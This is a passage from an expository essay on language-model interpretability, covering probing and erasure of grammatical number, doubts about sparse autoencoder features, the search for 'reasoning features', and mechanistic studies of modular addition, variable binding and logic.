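The usual solution is to ask what the state is supposed to track. Evolution presumably kept the frog's state because it helped frogs catch flies, so the state is wrong when a bee triggers it. Training could likewise keep states in a language model because they help it predict text. This test is harder to apply to the wormholes, because grouping them with tunnels may help a model predict science fiction. Predicting text also doesn't obviously give a state the job of tracking the world beyond the text. Millière and Buckner discuss a proposal that later training can give it that job, since people who rank a model's responses favour accurate ones.

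Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned information, use and the possibility of error into three testable criteria. In her view, representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like her first two but omits misrepresentation, arguing that whether a state is right or wrong explains nothing by itself. Under either definition, an error that researchers can trace to a particular state is good evidence of what that state represents.

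### Testing for singular and plural

The standard example is agreement between subject and verb. In "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies", the missing verb should be "goes", because the subject is "boy". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "keys", would choose "go". So a model that does well on many such sentences probably keeps track of whether the subject is singular or plural, and the three tests can show whether a given state represents this.

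**The probe.** Harding measures information by how much the activations reduce our uncertainty. If Z is the property and h the activations, the information is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before we look at the activations and H(Z | h) is what remains afterwards. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a probe with an average loss of 0.1 bits on new sentences indicates that the activations carry at least about 0.9 bits. A single activation means nothing by itself here, because it is informative only in comparison with the activations that other sentences produce.

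Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues ran this test on BERT in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022). They used linear probes, partly because a more powerful classifier might compute the number itself rather than extract it from the activations. The probes identified the number of a noun or a visible verb almost perfectly at every layer. At the position of a missing verb, the activations initially contained no information about number, but by the middle layers they contained nearly all of it, which must have come from other words in the sentence.

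**Removal.** BERT might still have ignored this information, so Lasri and colleagues erased it. If θ is the direction that the probe uses and r is the activation vector, they replaced r with

r′ = r − (θ·r / ‖θ‖²) θ,

which takes away the part of r that lies along θ. For example, if θ is (0.6, 0.8) and r is (2, 1), then θ·r is 2 and r′ is (0.8, −0.6). The probe now gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0, whatever the number of the noun was. They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the procedure until no linear probe could find the number. BERT chose the wrong verb form more often, and its accuracy fell most where the erasure had destroyed the most information.

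Erasing a direction may also damage something else. If it removed information about the sentence's structure, BERT could fail because it could no longer identify which noun was the subject. Harding therefore requires that erasing a direction leave information about other properties unchanged, though no experiment can check every property. Lasri and colleagues ran a partial control. They erased the directions for verb number from the noun's activations, and BERT did about as well as before. So erasing directions doesn't automatically break the model, and BERT apparently stores number differently in nouns and verbs.

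Erasing grammatical number at the noun did harm only up to layer 8, while erasing it at the missing verb did harm only in the last few layers. The information had evidently moved from the noun to the verb in between. Blocking the verb's attention to the noun lowered accuracy by only about 10%, but stopping every word from attending to the noun lowered it by up to 40%. Much of the information therefore reached the verb through other words.

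The test for misrepresentation starts from a mistake the network makes. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Given "An official estimate issued in 2003", it slightly preferred "suggest" to "suggests". Probes showed that in sentences the network got wrong, it often stored the subject's number (singular or plural) wrongly from the subject onwards, before any distracting noun appeared. The researchers therefore paused the network after the subject, shifted its activations slightly to move the probe's reading towards the right number, and let it continue. The network then clearly preferred "suggests".

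On the whole test, this correction raised accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on versions with random words in place of the original ones. The network got only 3 more of the 41 original sentences right, and 18 more of the 369 altered ones. The researchers also needed to know the right answer to make the correction. But a small change at the subject altered the choice of a verb several words later, as expected if the wrong grammatical number at the subject had caused the mistake.

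Other mistakes happen because a network fails to use information it has. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained a network to restore missing suffixes in Basque, whose verbs agree with more than the subject. Probes showed that the network's state mostly contained the right information even when the network chose the wrong suffix, so correcting the state in those cases would have achieved little.

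### A bridge, a board game and truth

The Golden Gate Bridge feature described earlier clearly carries information about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that any system good at predicting text will contain states that correlate with the bridge, whether or not those states are about it. They answer with the steering experiment, but that experiment doesn't show whether Claude relies on the feature in ordinary use. To find out, researchers could switch the feature off and ask Claude to name the orange bridge in San Francisco.

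Claude was wrong when it claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge, and Beckmann and Queloz take this misapplication to suggest that the feature has correct and incorrect uses. But the researchers caused that mistake, and one that Claude made by itself would be a better test. For example, Claude might mistake another red suspension bridge in a photograph for the Golden Gate. If the feature was active, and turning it down led Claude to name the right bridge, we could reasonably say that the feature had misrepresented the photograph.

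Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, comes closer to passing all the tests. In Othello, each player places a disc and flips any of the opponent's discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. A disc can change colour many times, and the list of moves never mentions the colours. Millière and Buckner report that linear probes could nevertheless read the state of the board from the network's activations. When researchers changed the activations to flip a disc, the network's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. This is stronger evidence of use than the steered Claude provides, because the rules of Othello determine which moves should become legal after the change.

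Later studies found that Othello-GPT works out the board using what researchers called a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that sometimes conflict, rather than one compact, consistent procedure. One such rule might apply only to a particular square after a particular move, and the network combines the results of many rules. The network may still represent the board, since its activations indicate the colour of each square and it depends on them to predict moves. But the studies do count against the idea that it has learned the general rule for flipping discs. Where the narrow rules conflict, the network may also misrepresent the colour of a square.

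It is harder to show that a model represents truth. Several probes seemed to detect whether a model represents a statement as true, which would be very useful, but some did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they were trained on. A probe that had learned nothing would be right about half the time, so these probes must have learned something that gave wrong answers on the negations.

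Suppose a probe has learned only to detect whether a city and a country belong together. It correctly rates "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Paris is the capital of Italy" as false. Adding "not" to each sentence doesn't change whether the city and country belong together, so the probe gives the same ratings and is now wrong both times. Millière and Buckner mention a similar explanation, that the probes had picked up on something like whether a sentence is a simple, positive one of the kind found on Wikipedia. The failure shows that these probes didn't find a general representation of truth, though the model could still have one somewhere else.

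### Are sparse autoencoder features the model's own units?

The Golden Gate Bridge feature was one of millions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and we can infer little about the rest from one good feature. Barez and colleagues list several known faults. Some features never become active, and others duplicate each other. A general feature can also fail to activate on cases that a narrower feature covers. For example, a feature for American states might not activate on Texas because Texas has its own feature. And autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn different features. If the dictionary listed the units that the model computes with, two training runs should produce much more similar features.

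In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good label shows that a feature reflects anything the model learned. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the parameters with random numbers. They trained autoencoders on the activations, had a language model label a sample of features, and checked whether it could use each label to pick out the words that activated the feature. In the larger models, the labels worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. The scores dropped to near chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

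A good label doesn't show that a feature represents anything, because even a network with random weights can have features that are easy to label. Such a network has learned nothing about Texas, but it gives the word "Texas" the same starting vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that reliably responds to that word. The feature carries information, but it fails the condition of use because the network can't do anything useful with it.

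Heap and colleagues did find one difference between trained and random models. In later layers, the trained models' features depended less on any single token, as we would expect if the models were building up more abstract features, while the random models' features stayed tied to one token or a few. They also mention an earlier study of transformers trained on chess, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. So autoencoders seem to pick up some of what models learn, but average label scores are a poor way to detect it.

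*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how many true features autoencoders find, using artificial activations whose features were known. The activations packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and each autoencoder was given the right dictionary size and the right number of active features. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Four designs of autoencoder all reconstructed these activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of their variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while one of the others recovered only 3 of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct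 activations fairly well even when almost all its directions are wrong, and how many true features it finds depends heavily on its design.

For real models there is no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had partly random components. They used activations from Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and repeated some of the tests on other layers and on Llama 3 8B. These are their main results, on scales where 1 is perfect:

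| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept, such as sentiment, from one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last test tries, for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. A partly random dictionary does this as well as a trained one, which is worrying. But in the version that came closest to the trained autoencoders, each of the roughly 74,000 directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from a random starting point, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variation reconstructed fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. The comparison mainly shows that the usual tests are too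 easy to pass, and Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on autoencoders.

They also cite studies in which autoencoders performed poorly on practical tasks. In Arora and colleagues' verb-agreement experiment, ordinary neurons did just as well as autoencoder features.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for features that predict when two small Gemma 3 models will get a multiple-choice question wrong. They found many, but some tracked incidental details, such as the letter of the correct option or the wording of the prompt. They filtered those out, then intervened on the remaining features one at a time and measured the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the strongest wrong one.

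Changing these features in the question or the answer options shifted the margin more, and corrected more wrong answers, than changing randomly chosen active features did, so the features influenced the models' choices. But few answers changed, and the direction of the effect wasn't stable when the researchers reordered the options or paraphrased the prompt. A feature that pushes towards the right answer in one format and away from it in another can't represent "this answer is wrong", even if it predicts errors well. HalluSAE, an earlier method for finding such features, shifted the margin further, but 95.5% of the features it relied on failed the check for incidental properties.

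So we should treat the label on an autoencoder feature as a hypothesis. Some features pass demanding tests, but a feature's presence in the dictionary, a neat label and a good average score are all weak evidence that the model uses the feature.

### The same representation in two kinds of system

Even if an internal state has passed every test and we are confident that it represents Texas, we still don't know whether the system inferred anything. For example, a simple program could have one table that lists the state for each city and another that lists the capital of each state. When someone enters "Dallas", the program finds "Texas" in the first table, stores it in a variable, looks that up in the second table and prints "Austin".

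The variable passes all three tests. We can read from it which state the city is in. If we erase it, the program can't answer. If somebody has mistakenly listed El Paso under New Mexico, the program prints "Santa Fe" for El Paso, but it prints "Austin" once we change the variable to "Texas". So the variable represents the state, and can misrepresent it, even though the program only looks up stored entries.

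A different system might read that an invented town is in Texas, combine this with the premise that Texas has just moved its capital to Houston, and answer "Houston". It could use the same procedure for invented states. This system would also need an internal state that represents Texas, and that internal state could pass the same tests. In Othello, too, a network could represent a square as black because it applied the general rule for flipping discs, or because one of hundreds of special cases happened to fit. To tell such systems apart, researchers have to find out how each one forms the representation and how it uses it.

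## Are there features for reasoning itself?

If a model can have a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, it might also have one that is active when the model reasons and inactive when it only recalls. We could check whether such a feature was active while the model completed the Dallas prompt, and so tell whether the model had inferred "Austin" or recalled it. Several groups have looked for features like this, and some report success.

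### How researchers find candidates

Most searches start by comparing a model's activations on two collections of text, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, sampled 1,000 texts from each and cut them to 64 tokens. The reasoning came from chains of thought about hard mathematics problems or general questions, and the other text came mostly from the web. They ran everything through a model and a sparse autoencoder and noted each feature's highest activation in each passage. Then they ranked the features by Cohen's d:

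d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation.

A feature that averages 6 on reasoning text and 2 on other text, with a standard deviation of 4, has a d of 1. Ma and colleagues kept the 100 highest-ranked features as candidates. Their average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, depending on the model, the layer and the reasoning texts. Statisticians conventionally call a d above 0.8 large, but the candidates don't separate the texts very cleanly. In one set with an average d of 0.83, the typical feature was more active on a random reasoning passage than on a random web passage only about two-thirds of the time.

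The last step is to amplify the best candidates. If x is the model's activation vector, w the feature's direction and f_max its highest activation on reasoning text, the experimenter replaces x with

x′ = x + γ f_max w,

where γ sets the strength. If the model then reasons at greater length or gets more answers right, researchers often conclude that the feature has something to do with reasoning.

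The comparison at the start is weak because the two collections differ in more than reasoning. The same problem arises when researchers compare questions instead of passages. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took the average activations for questions such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?" and subtracted the average for questions such as "What is the capital city of the USA?". The resulting direction separated the two types of question in all eight models they studied, across several subjects and languages. A question's position along this direction also followed GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.75 in two of the models.

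However, Hong and colleagues took these activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The direction may therefore show only that the model has recognised that a question needs reasoning, as a student can recognise an algebra problem without being able to solve it. Adding the direction did improve scores on reasoning questions, and subtracting it improved scores on memory questions, so it affects how the model answers. But an instruction to think carefully might do the same. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that a single direction can separate the two types of question, but asks whether further training changes that direction.

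A fairer comparison might be between good and bad reasoning. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 solutions that earned a high reward in training with 1,000 that earned a low one. This removes the contrast with web text, but the title suggests that the high-reward solutions may simply be more complete rather than better reasoned.

### Amplifying hesitation

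Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from vocabulary. DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought use words of doubt and reconsideration much more often than ordinary written solutions to the same problems do. The researchers chose ten such words and gave every feature a ReasonScore:

ReasonScore = (share of activation near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activation elsewhere).

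Each share compares the feature's average activation with that of all features together, and "near" means from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one to 1 if it responds equally to all of them. For a feature that responds equally to two of the ten, H is 0.30, which multiplies the first share by about 0.43. The score therefore favours features that respond to hesitation in general over those that respond to a single word.

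Galichin and colleagues applied this to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They kept the 200 highest-scoring features out of 65,536, read examples of each, and judged that 46 were associated with uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then amplified each of the 46 while the model solved MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, and eight lowered it by up to four points. The researchers also tested those nine, and one feature that shortened the chain of thought, on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The table shows four of the ten, with the average length of the chain of thought in thousands of tokens.

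| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, is four more problems out of 30. It is also the best result from ten features, so luck may have helped. The gains on MATH-500 are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the features using the same problems. Galichin and colleagues emphasise that amplification lengthened the chains of thought by up to 20.5% and improved accuracy, but these effects didn't always occur together, since feature 61104 gave the largest gain on AIME and made the chains shorter.

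Their most interesting claim is that the features exist only in reasoning models. To test this, they trained an autoencoder on the original Llama model with ordinary text, then trained it further after changing the model, the text or both. They counted a feature as present if the new autoencoder had a direction within about 46 degrees of it. With ordinary text, none of the 46 features appeared in either model. With chains of thought, 4% appeared in the original model and 51% or 60% in the reasoning model, depending on whether they changed the model or the text first.

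So the features are not just a by-product of feeding the model text full of hesitation, since the original model was given the same text. But further training may have rotated an existing direction by more than 46 degrees, as Galichin and colleagues acknowledge, and the method missed at least 40% of the features even when all of them should have been present. A reasoning model has also learned when to write "wait" itself, so it could have acquired a new feature that prepares it to write such words. That feature would pass this test even if it played no part in working out the answer.

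### Do the features follow the reasoning or the wording?

Ma and colleagues designed their tests to separate these possibilities. They set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It should be reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text. It should stay inactive on text that merely contains typical phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider". And it should stay active when someone rewords the reasoning. Comparing two collections of text checks only the first criterion.

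To check the second, they found the tokens that most activated each candidate and inserted a few of them into web passages, usually three in a passage of 64 tokens. They also tried inserting pairs and triples of words, and tokens with some of their usual context. They classed a feature as token-driven to some degree if any of these insertions raised its activation by a d of at least 0.2. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates met this threshold in the 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning text. In one case they examined closely, the insertions raised the average activation to the level found on real reasoning text.

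These percentages include small effects, and each feature is classified by the most effective of several insertions, which makes the test easier to fail. Only 23–66% of the candidates showed a large effect (a d of at least 0.8). The full set of 22 combinations also includes two older Gemma 2 models, Llama 3.1 8B and two other ways of ranking features. In the Gemma 2 models, no more than 8% of candidates showed a large effect. Many candidates were therefore more than simple word detectors, especially in the Gemma 2 models.

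Ma and colleagues gave up to 20 of the surviving features from each combination to another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. For each feature, Gemini read the texts that activated it, proposed what it detected and wrote two types of counterexample: passages without reasoning that were meant to activate the feature, and rewordings of real reasoning that were meant not to. If a feature's highest activation on the original reasoning was 20, the first type had to activate it above 10 and the second had to leave its activation below 1. Gemini had up to ten rounds to write three successful counterexamples of each type, and then gave a verdict on the feature.

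None of the 248 features from the main combinations passed, and neither did any from the other eight combinations. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "The problem asks". The sample included 40 features from Galichin and colleagues' autoencoder, but Ma and colleagues chose them by Cohen's d and did not specifically test the 46.

This is strong evidence against calling these features reasoning features, but the test is severe. A determined search may find counterexamples even for features we would otherwise accept, and it would help to know whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature could pass ten rounds of the same search. Gemini also both looked for the counterexamples and judged them. More importantly, the models in these tests were reading passages, not solving problems. A model can read somebody else's proof without inferring anything, or draw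 an inference from a web page that contains no argument. The experiment tested whether features detect reasoning in a text, which need not show whether the model itself is reasoning.

Ma and colleagues also amplified each of the three highest-ranked features of one Gemma 3 model. Accuracy on AIME went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% respectively, and accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They call these changes minimal, but the first two falls on GPQA are large. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model presumably often failed to give a usable answer. They don't rely much on this experiment, because they think that changes in test scores are weak evidence of what a feature represents, whether the scores rise or fall. For example, amplifying a feature that detects "wait" could lead a model to write "wait" and then check its work. Developers have raised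 scores on such tests just by adding that word when a model was about to stop.

The same explanation could apply to some steering experiments that were more successful. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying one or a few features at the first step of an answer made six models reason coherently without being told to. Those features clearly influence whether a model starts to write out steps, but the steps that follow may depend on different features.

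*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) tried the reverse, suppressing the most active features in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. This consistently disrupted the mathematical formatting and the box around the final answer. When the model wrote a chain of thought, its output also became longer and less informative. The study concludes that reasoning depends on many features acting together, not on a separate module.

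### Why an autoencoder might favour the cue word

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this failure. They model the activations on reasoning text as having two parts. One is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", which always lies along the same direction with strength a. The other has strength b and changes with the wording and the problem, so it spreads randomly and evenly over n further directions. They assume that the autoencoder's dictionary already contains all these directions, at right angles to each other, so any loss comes from the sparsity penalty λ.

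The penalty reduces the strength along every direction by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Let a, b and λ all equal 1. The cue has strength 1 in a single direction, so it keeps a strength of 0.5. If the varied part spreads over 16 directions, its typical strength in each is only 0.25, and most of it disappears. The theorem puts an upper limit on the share of the varied part's squared length that the autoencoder recovers on average:

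share ≤ √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√n / (2b).

With 16 directions, u is 2 and the limit is about 5%; with 64, u is 4 and the limit is about 0.007%. The cue keeps 25% of its squared length in both cases. So the autoencoder's description can keep a feature for "wait" while losing nearly everything else about the reasoning.

But the size of the effect depends heavily on the penalty. If λ is 0.2 instead of 1, the exact formula in the proof gives a recovered share of about 50% for 16 directions and 23% for 64, while the cue keeps 81%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep only the K largest activations. In these autoencoders, K has to grow almost in proportion to n to capture a constant share.

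They present the model to motivate their tests, not to fully explain how autoencoders learn. Its least realistic assumption may be that the varied part of reasoning has no structure. A language model working on the Dallas problem might use a few specific features, such as one for Texas and one for capitals, and an autoencoder could recover those. But those features would represent the contents of this piece of reasoning, and a different problem would activate others.

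Ma and colleagues draw conclusions only about single features that researchers selected by comparing activations. They don't claim that language models can't reason, that autoencoders can't find anything relevant to reasoning, or that amplifying the selected features can't be useful. They leave open the possibility that some features respond to both a cue word and an aspect of the reasoning, and that the relevant information is spread over many features or stored in a way that no single direction captures.

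### Does reasoning sit in one part of the network?

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for reasoning in the network's components. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions and identified the layers, attention heads and neurons that responded more to each type. Disabling the recall components lowered recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by only 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning accuracy by 14% and recall accuracy by 3%. Disabling a random set of components of the same size lowered each by about 2%.

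This two-way pattern is better evidence than a single loss would be. If damaging the reasoning components had lowered only the reasoning score, the reasoning questions might just have been harder and more sensitive to any damage. But there were only 30 questions of each type, and the main drops amount to about four questions. Fartale and colleagues also place reasoning in the deeper layers, but the layers they consistently found to specialise in it were 1, 2 and 18 of 28.

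It is also unclear what the reasoning questions have in common. Some asked the model to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language, such as Chickasaw, from a few translated sentences. Others stated a country's capital and the continent the country is in, then asked which continent the capital is in. A model could answer that from memory for Paris. Components that help a model read unfamiliar words would matter for the Chickasaw puzzles but not for naming the capital of France, so disabling them could produce the same pattern without impairing any inference.

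In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) propose a much more specific location for reasoning. Each attention layer ends with a matrix, the output projection, that combines its heads' results before they are added to the residual stream. Shao and Wu compared ordinary models with reasoning models trained from them and found that this matrix had usually changed the most. They then copied only the output projections of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters into its ordinary counterpart. Accuracy on AIME rose from 6.7% to 20.0%, close to the reasoning model's 23.3%. When they copied the MLPs or the other attention matrices instead, accuracy fell to zero.

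That is a striking result for a model assembled from two others without further training, but it amounts to a difference of four problems. At 7 billion parameters, the copied matrices made the answers longer but brought no notable gain. For larger models, Shao and Wu instead trained selected parts on 1,000 chains of thought. In a 32-billion-parameter model, training the output projections, along with the input and output layers and some small scaling parameters, raised AIME accuracy from 16.7% to 36.7%. Training the whole model gave the same AIME accuracy but did better on GPQA, with 59.1% against 52.0%. They didn't report training only the MLPs, so another part of the network might have served as well. Training may also change one part of the model while the reasoning happens in another, because a small adjustment in one place can make the model use abilities it already has elsewhere.

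Shao and Wu also set matrices to zero in 26 of a model's 64 layers to see which ones it needed for conversation. The model still held a sensible conversation after they zeroed the output projections, but it produced nonsense after they zeroed the query matrices. They conclude that conversation depends on the queries and not on the output projection, which they link to reasoning. But they tested only conversation here, so the experiment doesn't show that zeroing the output projections removed the model's ability to reason.

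The comparison also shows that damaging a component can give a misleading picture of what it does. The queries can affect the rest of the network only through the output projection. Setting that projection to zero removes everything attention contributes in those layers, including any effect of the queries, and the model could still hold a conversation. Without queries, however, attention gives every earlier token equal weight and passes a meaningless average to the next layer. The nonsense must have come from that average, not from the loss of something the queries normally provide.

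Selective damage can show that a behaviour depends on a component under certain conditions, but not that the behaviour takes place there. For example, damaging the part of a model that reads numbers would make it fail at arithmetic, even if it does the arithmetic elsewhere. To show that a component carries out a step of reasoning, researchers would have to say what it receives, what it computes from that and how later components use the result.

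### Does a missing feature count against reasoning?

The failure to find a reasoning feature is evidence against there being a single feature that we could read to detect reasoning or change to control it. It is very weak evidence about whether models reason, because a system can carry out a process without representing that it is doing so. A program for long division has variables for the divisor, the remainder and the current digit, but doesn't need one that means "I am dividing". A programmer could also add a variable called "reasoning" to a program that only looks up answers, and set it to 1 during every lookup. That variable would be perfectly correlated with the program's work, but it wouldn't be evidence that the program reasons.

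On most of the philosophical accounts discussed earlier, the same is true of a language model. If it applies one procedure to the premises about rain and about florps, its computation is non-content-specific, whether or not it has a feature that is active in both cases and no others. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow a system to follow a rule that it doesn't represent. The Taking Condition is stricter because it requires a state that represents the premises as supporting the conclusion. But that state would concern particular premises and a particular conclusion, and nobody in these studies looked for one. Researchers could learn more from the steps between the premises and the answer, where they can check whether changing what the model represents about the florp changes its answer about the quells.

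## What has been found inside models as they solve reasoning problems?

To find out whether one procedure produces both "wet" and "dask", a researcher has to follow the computation from the premises to the answer. Researchers have done this most completely in small networks trained on a single task, and then looked for similar steps in the much larger models behind chatbots. In each case we want to know what intermediate results the network computes, whether changing them changes the answer, and whether the network uses the same steps when the content is different.

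### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock. On a clock with 12 hours, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again at 12. In general, the answer is the remainder when we divide a + b by some number p. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on this task and worked out its method. The network gives every candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = the sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

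where k runs over a few whole numbers that the network settled on during training. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. If c is the right remainder, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every term in the sum equals 1.

Take p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4. The sum is 7, so the answer should be 2. With k = 1 and k = 2, the scores are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Score |
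|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads by 0.69, and with both values of k it leads by 2.5. Using several values of k matters more when p is large. If p is 113 and the network uses only k = 1, the wrong answers on either side of the right one score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, so a tiny error could put one of them ahead.

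The network can compute these cosines because it stores each number as an angle on a circle. The identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y gives the cosine of the combined angle from the sines and cosines of the separate angles, so adding two numbers is equivalent to rotating by one angle and then the other. Nanda and colleagues checked this account partly by ablating (removing) particular frequencies (values of k) from the computation.

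This is one of the clearest cases of a general procedure found in a neural network. The same calculation handles every pair of numbers, including pairs that weren't in the training data. The network first memorised its training examples, then much later, and quite suddenly, became good at new ones. Researchers call this grokking. Beckmann and Queloz recount that a researcher discovered it after going on holiday without stopping a training run. They add that the network usually becomes simpler inside at that point, as if it had replaced a long list of examples with a compact rule.

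### Following variables through a program

A general procedure doesn't always replace what a model had already learned. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 38-million-parameter transformer on 17-line programs. A program might include the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", and end with a query for the value of z. As in the assignment chains discussed earlier, each lookup depends on the one before. The chains had one to four links, and other chains served as distractors.

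The network's accuracy rose in jumps. At first the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% right. Then it learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This raised its accuracy to 56%, because the longer chains in these programs tended to start near the top. Much later it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy on new programs passed 99.9%.

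To see how the network followed these chains, Wu and colleagues made a second version of each program with a different starting number, say 3 instead of 8. They then patched activations from the second run into the first, one position at a time, and looked for places where this changed the answer to 3. The value moved from line to line along the chain, mostly between layers 6 and 9, before other attention heads brought it to the end of the program. One head in layer 8 helped with both the second and third links, so the network doesn't have entirely separate machinery for each link.

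They also found that the network keeps numbers and variable names in different parts of its activation space. Swapping only the 10 dimensions that best predicted the number changed the output as expected 92% of the time, and swapping the 26 that best predicted the variable name did so 87% of the time. The procedure works for any letters and digits, so it is a good example of what Shea calls non-content-specific computation. (Part of it is still obscure, though. In the longest chains, the researchers lost track of the value after the second link.)

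Yet the network still used its old shortcut after training had finished. When the answer is on the first line, an early layer copies that number to the end of the program, and changing the copy changed the final answer more than 80% of the time. The chain-following procedure overrides the shortcut only when the first line would give the wrong answer. Someone who studied only programs with the answer on the first line could therefore conclude that the network never learned to follow variables.

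The new programs in this test came from the same generator as the training programs, and no chain had more than four links. Valle and Reid (2026) show why that matters in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*. They trained networks of about a million parameters to read a string of nested brackets and output the opening brackets that lead to the innermost pair. For "[(){[]}]" the answer is "[{[". Networks trained only on strings of 32 pairs nested 16 deep got 99.8% of new strings with the same length and depth right, but only 35% at other lengths and 0% at other depths. They had evidently learned something tied to one depth, which a test on new strings of that depth couldn't have revealed.

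Training on a range of depths helped a lot. When Valle and Reid left only the middle depths out of training, the networks got 81% of problems at those depths right without written steps and 98% with them. At depths greater than any in training, accuracy fell to 51% without steps and 67% with them. The content of the steps also mattered. When the researchers replaced it with dots, accuracy on the middle depths dropped to 4%.

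### Logic in models that learned from text

An ordinary language model's training data isn't designed to teach it one procedure, so it is harder to know what to look for inside it. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks whether C is true. It is, because B is false. The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

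Chen and colleagues first replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with an average, layer by layer. Replacing the facts did the most damage in the early layers, the formula in the middle layers, and the question in the late layers. To check whether these stages just followed the order of the prompt, the researchers put the formula before the facts and repeated the test. The order of the stages stayed the same.

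Next they changed "B is False" to "B is True", which makes C false, and restored the original activations one position at a time. The original answer came back mainly when they restored the last token of each part of the prompt: the truth value in the early layers, the end of the formula in the middle layers, and the end of the question in the late layers. Some attention heads also retrieved the truth values again when they were needed. On harder problems, the truth values kept affecting the answer in late layers. The size of this effect had an average correlation of 0.45 with difficulty.

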